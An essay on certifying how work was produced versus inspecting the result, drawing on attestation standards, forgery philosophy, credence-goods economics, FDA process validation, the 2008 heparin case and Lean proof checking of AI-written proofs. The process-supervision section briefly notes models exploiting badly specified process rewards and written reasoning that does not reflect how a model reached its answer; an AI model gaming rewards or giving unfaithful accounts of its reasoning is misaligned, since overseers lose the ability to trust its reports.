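# Certifying How Work Was Produced Instead of Inspecting the Result

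## Judging a work and judging how it was made

People decide whether to trust a piece of work in roughly two ways, by examining it or by taking someone's word about the conditions in which it was made. A builder can test a batch of bolts, or buy from a factory that an inspector visits. Most of the time people do some of both without noticing the difference. The difference matters more now that AI systems write essays, proofs and programs that look like the work of a skilled person, because it is harder to tell from the finished product who or what made it.

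An examiner can tell whether a student's proof is correct by checking that each line follows from the ones before. But the examiner often can't tell whether the student wrote it alone, in three hours, without AI, because a friend could have dictated the same lines or a language model could have supplied them in seconds.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | With a person | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
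| Output inspection | Judging a work by examining the work itself | An examiner reads the proof line by line | A proof-checking program runs through a proof that a model wrote |
| Condition of production | A fact about how, where, when, with what help or by whom a work came about | The student had three hours and no phone | The model had no internet access while it wrote the code |
| Environment attestation | Evidence, with a person or device vouching for it, that a work came about under stated conditions | A proctor signs a report on the exam room | A processor signs a report naming the program it has loaded |
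| Provenance | The record of where a work came from and what happened to it | Dated drafts with a tutor's comments | A log of which model drafted a report and who edited it |
| Relying party | Whoever must decide whether to trust the work | A university that admits the student on her exam result | A company deciding whether to run code that an AI agent wrote |
| Trust anchor | The person, institution or device whose word the relying party accepts without further proof | The examination board | The chip maker whose key vouches for the processor |

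"Relying party" and "trust anchor" come from computer security, where they have exact meanings. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one machine can show another that it is in a good state. A device, the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy and with known good values, then issues a result. The relying party reads the result and applies its own policy. A trust anchor is a public key that someone stored in advance, together with limits on what its owner may vouch for. Deciding to store the key takes judgment, after which checking signatures against it is mechanical.

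The same document describes two models by analogy with everyday life. In the passport model, the attester goes to the verifier once and carries the result to anyone who asks, as a student carries an exam certificate from one university to the next. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier for an opinion. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party that may inform that choice. Attestation can supply evidence of trustworthiness, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the other party.

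It also matters who collects the evidence. Exams have proctors because a student's own word isn't enough. *Humanly* (2026), a paper on a writing platform that logs its users' activity, likewise holds that the platform should issue the evidence rather than rely on the writer's assertion.

### What the page can settle

Correctness, function and content are properties of the work, while author, time and help received are part of its history. A program that sorts a list will sort it whoever wrote the code. *Who Wrote This?*, by the mathematical scientist Santiago Schnell (2026), expresses this distinction formally. Let Z be the complete history of a text and X the finished text. A label such as "AI-written" is some function of the history, Y = g(Z), but a reader who has only the text must guess Y from X. If two different histories could have produced the same text, no reader can be certain from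 the text alone which one did. A short proof of a standard theorem must be close to the worst case, since there are few good ways to prove it and the same proof may come from a student, a textbook or a model.

"Did she write it?" also combines several questions. Schnell distinguishes attribution (which source or process best explains the text), authentication (what connects this work to this person) and compliance (whether the work was produced under the permitted conditions). A student can be the author of her proof and still have broken the rules by asking a model for a hint. *Humanly* lists similar cases for prose: a human draft that AI polished or translated, an AI draft that a human polished, and human writing that sounds like AI. A school might well allow AI to polish a human draft but forbid the reverse, even though both can produce the same paragraph.

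A correct proof proves a particular statement, which may not be the one the examiner had in mind. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a framework for checking AI-produced research, a passing check certifies only the artefact checked, not the claim its author made, and no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. In a small trial of the framework, the tools refuted one reading of an ambiguous claim and proved another. This limits what inspecting the output can establish, but a person who understands both the claim and the formal statement can compare them without knowing anything about the author.

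Academic journals long had no need to judge a paper separately from how it was produced. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Publication* that publication has always certified both that the knowledge holds and that a qualified human contributed it, and that reviewers could certify both at once while humans wrote everything. With automated research pipelines, a sound paper is no longer evidence of a human contribution. Lu and colleagues propose keeping quality review as it is and adding a separate grade for contribution, based on whether the best pipeline available at the time of submission could have produced the paper. This is ingenious because reviewers can apply the grade without relying on the author's honesty. But the grade reflects how the paper could have been produced, not how it was, so a researcher who worked out by hand something a pipeline could also have found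 would be placed in the pipeline-reachable category. Such a grade doesn't help an examiner, who wants to know whether a particular student solved the exam problems, even if a model could probably solve them all.

### Goodman's perfect forgery

Painting is a harder test of the line between a work and its history. In *Arte y autenticidad*, the Spanish translation of a chapter from his *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a superb imitation. Documents show that one is the original, and X-rays, microscopes and chemical analysis show that the other is a recent fake. The viewer sees no difference and wouldn't know if someone swapped the pictures overnight. Goodman asks whether there is still an aesthetic difference between them.

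In *Artistic Crimes*, his 1979 essay on forgery, the philosopher Denis Dutton reports Arthur Koestler's view that whether an object is original or forged has no bearing on its aesthetic qualities, so a buyer who insists on the original is confused or a snob. Nelson Goodman thinks there is an aesthetic difference, though he does not argue that the original must be the better painting. He argues that knowing which picture is the fake gives the viewer evidence that there may be a difference they can learn to see. That knowledge makes looking at the pictures now a way of training to see the difference, and so it changes how the viewer ought to look at them.

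That argument may or may not succeed as aesthetics, but Goodman's next question, why people can forge a painting but not a poem, bears more directly on the student. He calls a work autographic when "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*). Painting is autographic because it has no alphabet to separate the features that make a canvas *Lucretia* from those that are accidental, so the only way to establish that a canvas is the genuine *Lucretia* is to establish that Rembrandt painted it. A poem does have an alphabet, so any copy with the right letters, spaces and punctuation in the right order is as genuine as the manuscript. Goodman calls such works allographic. On his account, forgery is a false claim to the history of production that an original requires, and a poem can't be forged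 because a copy needs only the right spelling to be genuine.

A proof is a text, so nobody can forge one in this sense. A copied proof is the same proof and just as correct, but someone can still plagiarize it. D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*, imagine a student who writes out a two-line poem by Ezra Pound. Her copy is a genuine instance of the poem. It is evidence of her penmanship, not her poetic ability, and she does wrong only if she presents the poem as her own. They suggest that works like this are both formal structures and historical products, and that people shift between the two meanings when they talk about them.

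The examiner can slip in the same way from judging the proof to judging how it was made. Checking the proof settles whether it is correct, but a correct proof is evidence about the student only if she produced it the way she claims. In a story by Borges, a Frenchman named Pierre Menard sets out to compose a text identical, word for word, to *Don Quixote*. Goodman counts the result as another copy of Cervantes's text. A student who reinvents the textbook proof without having seen it is in Menard's position. She deserves full marks, but the examiner cannot tell from the page that she did not copy.

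Dutton better explains why people care how a work was made. He treats every work of art as the end product of a performance, and one of his everyday examples of a performance is a student's in an examination. In his main example, a listener named Smith admires the speed of a Liszt recording until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but Smith was wrong about what the pianist had achieved, and Dutton considers forgery one kind of misrepresented achievement. This explanation fits most situations in which people want conditions certified. A university cares about the ability that a proof indicates, whereas an engineer who needs the theorem for a calculation can use the proof whoever wrote it. Dutton also accepts that if speeding up recordings became normal, listeners would credit the engineers. Which conditions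 are worth certifying therefore depends on what people currently count as the achievement.

### Traces and watermarks

Sometimes a work's history does leave physical traces in it. Han van Meegeren forged Vermeers that leading authorities accepted as genuine, including one accepted in 1937 as Vermeer's masterpiece. He revealed the fraud himself after the Dutch authorities arrested him at the end of the war on suspicion of selling a national treasure to the enemy. Some critics still didn't believe him, but Dutton reports that measurements of lead and radium isotopes in the pigment later confirmed his confession. The balance of those isotopes depends on the age of the paint, so in this case examining the object did settle a fact about its past.

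Goodman noticed that by the 1960s even a moderately trained amateur could tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer and would wonder how any expert had missed the difference. His explanation is that experts judged each new painting against the "Vermeers" they had already accepted, so every fake they accepted made another mistake more likely. Once the fakes were grouped separately, the differences became plain. People first learned from evidence outside the paintings who had painted which pictures, and that knowledge made inspection better. Software that tries to recognise AI-written text likewise depends on samples whose origin is already known.

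Typed words carry no physical trace of their origin, but a developer can make a model leave a mark, called a watermark, as it writes. In one common design, the model uses a secret rule before each word to pick half of its vocabulary, then slightly favours words from that half. A writer who doesn't know the rule will use favoured words about half the time, so a 200-word passage should contain around 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about seven. Anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured words, and a count of 150 would be seven standard deviations above chance.

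Watermarking combines inspecting a work with certifying its production. The checker finds the mark by examining the text, but the mark carries information about the text's history only because somebody who controlled the generator put it there. In Schnell's terms, a watermark changes the probability that the model produces each possible text. A signed provenance record leaves the text unchanged and gives the verifier separate evidence to check, although a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. *Humanly* points out that watermarking covers only text generated with the watermark enabled, not arbitrary mixtures of human and AI writing. A clear mark in the student's proof would be strong evidence that a particular generator produced those words, but a proof without one may come from a person or from a model whose maker never added a mark.

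### Licences, graded steps and signatures

A medical licence, a reputation and a model's high benchmark score all certify the worker. They are useful because they carry over from one job to the next, but they don't establish what happened on a particular job. A brilliant student may still have copied this proof. Oral examinations are harder to classify. Schnell recommends them because they produce fresh observations under controlled conditions, but grants that they do not perfectly reconstruct the history of the submitted document. A student who defends her proof well shows that she understands it, which may be all the instructor wanted to know, but she doesn't show that she worked alone.

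Attestation can also work without identifying the worker. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that the typing, pauses and revisions in a writing session fit the pattern of human composition. The proof does not disclose the raw behavioural data or intermediate drafts. A successful proof certifies that a human composed the text but not who, so an examiner would also need evidence of the writer's identity.

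The machine learning term "process supervision" can be confused with certifying a process. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes it as training a model by rewarding each correct step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. It defines a process reward as a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which each term scores one step given the problem and the steps so far. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain where a verifier exists, but they don't identify which step went wrong. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they take more work to collect and are easier for a model to exploit when badly specified. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from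 single steps to whole trajectories.

Process supervision is still a form of output inspection, because the grader reads text that the model wrote, only more of it. Similarly, a teacher who gives partial credit line by line doesn't learn who supplied the lines. The written reasoning is also not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites cases in which models made errors in their intermediate steps and still produced correct final answers, which suggests that they may have used computation that didn't appear in the written steps.

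Digital signatures cause a different confusion because they look like proof of origin. *Witnessd* (2026) uses the example of Alice, who signs a document with her private key. The signature proves that she holds the key and stands behind the content, but not that she wrote any of it. Signing every draft doesn't solve this, since a chain of valid signatures shows only that she committed to each version. If the student signs her proof, the university learns whom to hold responsible. It still needs a witness to confirm the three hours and the absence of AI, and the witness's signature is evidence only of what the witness could observe.

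Devices have the same weakness as human witnesses. A processor can sign a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it is running. According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, which develops hardware security standards for the industry, that fingerprint is meaningful only once someone has linked it to something like an audit of the code. A customer who hasn't seen an audit learns which program the machine ran, but not whether the program is any good.

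For any method of inspection or attestation, from a proctored exam to the log of an AI agent's actions, we can ask which claims about the work or its history it can support, and what the relying party must still take on trust. An examiner needs only to read a student's proof carefully to vouch for the mathematics, but a university that wants to know what happened during the three-hour exam must trust the proctor.

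## The arguments for and against certifying the process

Most arguments for certifying how work was produced come from a management scholar, several economists, trade lawyers and drug regulators, none of whom were thinking about AI. Some care about the process because a good process tends to yield a good product. Others care about it for its own sake, the way a university cares whether a student worked alone. An objection that refutes one kind of argument often doesn't affect the other.

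### Ouchi's table

The management scholar Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argues that a manager can measure only two things, what workers do and what results from it. Watching workers makes sense if the manager understands how their actions lead to the result. Measuring the result makes sense if somebody can do so with reasonable precision. Either condition can hold without the other, which gives four cases:

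| | The manager fully understands how the work produces results | The manager doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Watch the work or measure the result (the Apollo moon programme) | Measure the result (a women's fashion boutique) |
| Results are hard to measure | Watch the work (a tin-can plant) | Rely on ritual, ceremony and shared values, or "clan" control (a corporate research laboratory) |

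In the tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows that good cans are coming out "even without looking". Cans are easy to measure, which makes this an odd example for that row, but Ouchi's point seems to be that nobody has to measure them. No one can write rules for choosing next season's dresses, but a boutique owner can look up each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover stock. Apollo's managers could check both the process and the result, because engineers could specify every step and everyone could see whether the capsule came back. They had hundreds of ground controllers watch every step because even one failure would have been too serious.

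The research laboratory meets neither condition. No rules lead reliably to a discovery, and it may take fifty years to see what a discovery was worth. Ouchi thinks such a laboratory relies instead on carefully recruiting a few scientists whose long training has taught them the right values, then maintaining those values through seminars, conferences and journal articles. Hospitals do something similar when they rely on a doctor's certification, which Ouchi sees as an assurance of integrity as well as skill. This approach certifies the worker, and it requires a stable group whose members share values, so it is of little use between strangers.

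The premise about understanding is the weaker one. Few people understand their own work as well as an engineer understands a canning line, and nobody understands a language model that well. Someone watching a model write a program can catch it cheating, but no list of steps guarantees a correct program. The premise about measuring results is also doubtful, because, as Ouchi concedes, no accounting figure fully measures how a department is doing.

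Inspecting results and supervising work also differ in cost. Ouchi studied a company whose purchasing department had 22 people buying about 100,000 different items from 3,000 manufacturers, while its warehouses employed 1,400. He attributes much of the gap to competitive bidding and to the ease of sampling a delivered part, whereas a warehouse foreman has to watch people work. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the 1,400 include the people who pack the boxes. But comparing the 22 buyers with the warehouses' roughly 150 managers still suggests that checking what arrives is cheap when it's possible at all.

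Ouchi treats behaviour only as a means of producing results, so his table doesn't help a university that supervises an exam to find out who did the work.

### Qualities that buyers cannot see

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an experience good, which the buyer can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge after purchase. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers whether or not the appendix was diseased, and never learns which it was.

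Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the argument. The seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. It's also cheaper for one expert to both diagnose the problem and fix it, so the expert profits from the work they recommend. Customers can usually tell whether a repair worked but not whether they needed all of it, so sellers tend to prescribe too much. Chiu and Karni cite a finding that people in the Swiss canton of Ticino had on average a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. In a field experiment in Athens, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the city.

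Economists have since extended the term to goods like organic eggs, where buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. The argument for certification is clearest for these goods. The buyer cares about a quality that using the product never reveals, but an outsider can observe it during production at a reasonable cost, so the buyer should pay for the outsider to certify it.

One could object that using the product does reveal something, or that fraud need not follow even when it reveals nothing. Chiu and Karni prove that their model has no equilibrium without fraud, but the model has two competing repair shops with queues, and they warn against generalizing from it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, study conditions under which competition eliminates fraud. One of these is that customers can verify which service they received,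 so someone still has to establish what was done. A more serious difficulty is that an inspection is itself a credence good, since people who buy certified eggs can't observe the inspector's visit any more than they can observe the hens.

Trade lawyers have disputed whether buyers, or their governments, may treat goods differently because of how they were made when the method leaves no trace in the product. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) considered an American ban on tuna from Mexico, whose fleet killed more dolphins than American law allowed. The panel ruled against the United States, reasoning that under the rules products are compared with products, and that a dolphin's death doesn't change the tuna. GATT's members never adopted the report, but exporting countries reasonably worried that an importer allowed to reject identical goods because of how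 foreigners made them could impose its own policies abroad or shelter its own producers.

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, took a different view in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't require turtle excluder devices, which let sea turtles escape from the nets. The judges accepted that a country could in principle restrict imports on such grounds to conserve natural resources, but found that the United States had applied its ban unfairly. The United States had pressed other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had turned away shrimp from boats that used the device if their government lacked American certification. It then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy.

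The later view seems right to me for certification generally, not only for trade. A turtle's death is a real consequence of catching shrimp, even if it doesn't affect the shrimp. But a certificate held by a government is poor evidence of what one boat did, just as a school's good reputation is poor evidence of how one student did on an exam.

### Testing a few tablets out of two million

Drug regulators want the process certified for a more practical reason, which is that testing a sample can miss bad tablets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a manufacturer who tests 100 tablets from a batch of two million, since testing destroys tablets that patients could have used. If a share p of the tablets is bad and the test always recognises a bad one, the probability that a random sample of n tablets reveals no bad ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ.

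| Bad tablets in the batch of two million | Share of the batch | Chance that a sample of 100 contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 tablets to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000 bad ones. If only 20 were bad, it would need to test about 280,000, or 14% of the batch.

The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) also points out that tests can miss defects in the items tested. In one case, inspectors looked at an infant warmer and missed a defective weld, which later failed. Finding the defect would have taken destructive testing or expensive equipment. In another case, machining left microscopic scratches on a wire support in heart valves, and the valves fractured in use even though every material and dimension met its specification.

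The FDA's answer is process validation, which means gathering documented evidence that a process will consistently yield a product that meets its specifications. A manufacturer writes a plan, runs the process repeatedly, including under the worst likely conditions, and records the results. It repeats some of this work after any change that could affect the product. For instance, a firm that replaces its tablet blender but keeps the old mixing time may produce tablets of different strengths. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which replaced the earlier guideline, divides the work into designing the process, showing that it works at commercial scale, and monitoring it for as long as production continues.

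In 1987 the FDA wrote that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". By 2011 it said only that inspection and testing can't adequately assure quality on their own. The arithmetic of sampling supports the milder claim, because small samples miss rare defects. But that isn't an argument against testing every item when doing so takes little effort. A program that checks a formal proof, for example, goes through every line.

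Process validation also depends on samples, but of runs rather than tablets. The 1987 guideline cites an industry standard for sterilising medical devices that calls for at least three successful runs. A process that fails one time in ten would pass three independent runs 73% of the time. The FDA partly addresses this by saying that manufacturers should choose difficult conditions for the runs and keep collecting data afterwards. But someone still has to test products to learn which conditions yield good ones, and the FDA says that validation and end-product testing are not mutually exclusive.

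In its guideline, the FDA says that validation may have limited use when a manufacturer makes a product only once, and it expects much more extensive testing of that product. Most essays and research papers are one-off products in this sense. A laboratory can validate an AI system over thousands of similar tasks, but that record is weaker evidence of how the system will handle a new kind of problem than a sterilizer's record is of how it will handle the next load.

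### Holmström on extra evidence

If neither inspection nor certification is complete, it seems natural to use both. The economist Bengt Holmström worked out when a second source of evidence is worth having in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). An employer can't see how hard a worker tries. She sees an outcome x, which depends on the worker's effort a and on luck, and she may also see a signal y, such as a supervisor's report. If the worker dislikes risk and the employer doesn't mind it, the best wage s(x, y) satisfies

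1/u′(s(x, y)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, y; a) / f(x, y; a)

Here u′ is the extra satisfaction the worker gets from a little more money, f is the probability of seeing that outcome and signal given the effort, and fₐ is the rate at which f changes as effort rises. λ and μ are positive constants. The fraction on the right measures how strongly the evidence indicates hard work. If it changes with y when x stays the same, the wage should depend on y and the report has value. If it depends only on x, the report adds no information about effort beyond the outcome, and tying pay to the report would only make the worker's pay depend more on luck.

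The same reasoning applies to a buyer choosing a supplier. Suppose a careful supplier's batches pass a product test 95% of the time and a careless supplier's pass 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the supplier is careful by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Suppose also that an unannounced visitor finds clean equipment at 90% of careful plants and 30% of careless ones, regardless of the test result. A pass and a clean visit together multiply the odds by about 3.2. A certificate that the factory prints automatically for every batch that passes would add no evidence beyond the pass itself.

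Holmström's theorem is open to several objections. It shows that an informative signal has some value, but that value may be less than a supervisor's salary. The theorem also assumes that the worker dislikes risk. A worker who didn't mind risk could rent the business and keep whatever it earned, so the employer would have no reason to watch. The formula also treats the odds behind each signal as known. The visitor in the example finds clean equipment at only 30% of careless plants because the owners haven't prepared. Once those owners learn what visitors look for, they may clean the equipment and save money elsewhere.

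### Rules, change and the regress

The sociologist Robert Merton described a version of this problem in 1940, in which officials begin by following rules to achieve something, and in time following the rules becomes the aim. Similarly, if a university rewards students for a tidy history of drafts, some will spend their time tidying the drafts. Ouchi adds that close monitoring can offend people's sense of autonomy until they merely comply, and then they need even closer monitoring.

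The best reply is that people game results too. A student can memorise answers, and a manufacturer can tune a product to the test. The objection is therefore a reason to certify only conditions that somebody has linked to an outcome, and to keep checking that link, rather than a general reason to prefer inspection. The FDA's definition of validation requires this, at least on paper.

Certification can also entrench one way of working. If every change means new paperwork, a firm may keep an old method when a better one exists. Ouchi worries about this where people understand the work poorly, because experiment and variety are most useful there. The shrimp ruling suggests one reply, which is to specify what a process must achieve and accept any method that achieves it. The 1987 guideline likewise allows firms to follow procedures other than those it describes. I think this answers only part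 of the objection, because somebody must then measure results to decide whether two methods are equally effective, and the process was often certified because results were hard to measure.

The most general objection to certifying the process is that it starts a regress. A buyer trusts a factory because an inspector vouches for it, trusts the inspector because an agency does, and so on. The chain ends only at a trust anchor, which the buyer accepts without asking who vouches for it. Inspecting the output has the same problem, because someone has to vouch for the test and the instrument. The regress rules out certainty, but a buyer doesn't need certainty if they can find independent evidence, from sources that fail for different reasons. If two inspectors each miss a bad plant one time in ten, independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second inspector copies the first one's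 report, both miss it one time in ten.

### Heparin in 2008

Heparin is a blood thinner that hospitals use in surgery and dialysis. Most of the American supply begins in China, where small workshops extract it from pig intestines, dealers called consolidators pool the crude material, and larger plants refine it into the active ingredient. In January 2008, dialysis patients in the United States began having severe allergic reactions. Investigators soon suspected heparin from the company Baxter, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. Baxter's active ingredient came from Changzhou SPL, a plant in China.

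The heparin had passed the standard tests. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues (2019), in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, explain that quality control relied mainly on tests of potency, or how well a sample prevented clotting. Chemists assumed that anything mixed into heparin would weaken it. But someone had mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered dietary supplement that also prevents clotting. An FDA official told congressional investigators that the adulterant cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin.

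Supervision of the plant had failed as well. When Baxter applied in 2004 to switch its supply from Wisconsin to Changzhou, an FDA employee picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical", according to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008). The FDA had visited the other plant in 2002 to inspect its production of a diuretic and an antibiotic, and an official decided that no new inspection was necessary. So the FDA approved Baxter's new supplier without inspecting it. Baxter did audit the right plant in September 2007, and its auditors treated the problems they found as resolved. Five months later, FDA inspectors found failings serious enough to block the plant's exports.

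The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) to Changzhou SPL shows how a procedure can be followed without serving its purpose. The plant defended itself by citing two "successful" validation studies, but neither had tested whether the process could remove impurities. The plant also ignored a preliminary audit that had worked. After judging one workshop unacceptable, it used that workshop's crude heparin in lots that it shipped to the United States.

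The subcommittee's staff concede that a proper inspection in 2004 could not have detected a counterfeit ingredient that arrived later, though it might have exposed the plant's weak control over its suppliers. A later laboratory study, *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, concludes that someone added the contaminants deliberately in the first steps of preparation. Even a perfect report on the refinery would not have covered those steps.

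Investigators ran into the regress when they tried to follow the chain upstream. Two consolidators refused the FDA full access, and one of them wouldn't let inspectors walk through its laboratory. The FDA classified both visits as "no action indicated", the label it uses when it sees no need to act. Chinese authorities had sealed some firms' heparin, which kept at least one firm from identifying which suppliers had sold it contaminated material. GAO reports that the FDA never found the original source of the contamination.

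Certification also made it harder to replace the bad heparin. Baxter and a competitor, APP, each supplied about half of the American market, and the FDA delayed Baxter's wider recall until it was sure APP could produce enough. APP later applied for approval of another manufacturing site in July 2008 and received it in October. APP officials said a special procedure had saved months. This is some evidence for the entrenchment objection, although few patients would want a new heparin plant to open without review.

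Patients' reactions gave the first warning, but they were a poor test for contamination. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, think it likely that millions of Americans received contaminated heparin. Most recipients had no adverse reaction, according to Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections*. For them, heparin was a credence good in the strict sense. The death toll is also uncertain. The subcommittee's staff counted at least 81 deaths associated with contaminated heparin, and Devlin and colleagues put the number in North America above 100. But the FDA could not tie any particular death to the contaminant, because its data were limited and many of the patients were already very ill.

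Better inspection of the product did identify the contaminant. Chemists examined samples with techniques that reveal molecular structure, and on March 6, 2008 the FDA published screening methods that any laboratory could use. By June 2010 the agency had collected 141 samples of imported heparin and found three contaminated. Retrospective tests showed that contaminated material had entered Changzhou SPL's supply as early as 2006, before Baxter's audit. American standards now require tests of heparin's molecular structure as well as its potency.

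Devlin and colleagues warn that the new heparin screening focuses on the 2008 contaminant and may miss a different one. Inspectors at the workshops could catch someone adding a cheap powder even if they didn't know in advance which powder to test for. But this works only if inspectors visit, and the FDA did not inspect any Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis.

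## Results that can be checked without trusting their maker

The standard tests missed the contaminant in heparin because they measured potency, and the contaminant was potent too. A mathematical proof, by contrast, contains everything that makes it correct, so a computer can check all of it if the author writes it out fully enough. This makes formal mathematics the best case for output inspection. Computer checking matters more now that AI systems write proofs too long for anyone to read.

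### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the software mathematicians most often use for this. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

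In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly a category of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Suppose p proves that the square of any even number is even, and q proves that 6 is even. Applying p to 6 and q gives a proof that 36 is even. Before accepting this proof, the checker confirms that q proves exactly what p requires. If q proved only that 6 is a multiple of three, the checker would reject the step. A long proof contains a huge number of routine steps like this one.

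In the proof assistant Lean, no proof counts until a small program called the kernel accepts it. The rest of Lean can be unreliable without making a false theorem pass, including the elaborator, which turns readable code into the objects that the kernel checks. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the elaborator as untrusted by design. The kernel's verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether the author is honest.

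### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night.

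The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and listed four things the volunteers had established.

The first was that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained that statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. The statement is one line long: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no natural value at 1.

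Next, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. This resembles reproducible builds, in which people compile a program separately and compare the results. The volunteers also wrote a short file containing only the statement from Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Finally, several checkers went through the exported proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged many of these runs on the first day. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda, which shares no code with Lean's kernel, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. No checker found an error, but older versions of two checkers could not check the file because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Another checker ran out of its allotted steps on five of the 175,187 modules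 and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo, starting from the files Alpöge published. All the modules compiled, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again. Rubinstein's team ran six kernels on the rewritten proof, and after five hours all six had accepted it.

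Rubinstein is also writing an account for human readers. Its second version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those claims. The checks established that the theorem is true well before mathematicians had a complete explanation of why.

### What the checks leave on trust

A kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. De Moura, who created Lean, traced the failure in Lean's kernel to a missing check on one kind of definition. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which an update had already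 fixed.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was harsher in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, writing that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares storing huge proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. He adds that a later search, with help from OpenAI, found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This answers much of Paulson's objection, though the search found bugs rather than false theorems that someone had tried to pass off as true.

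A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

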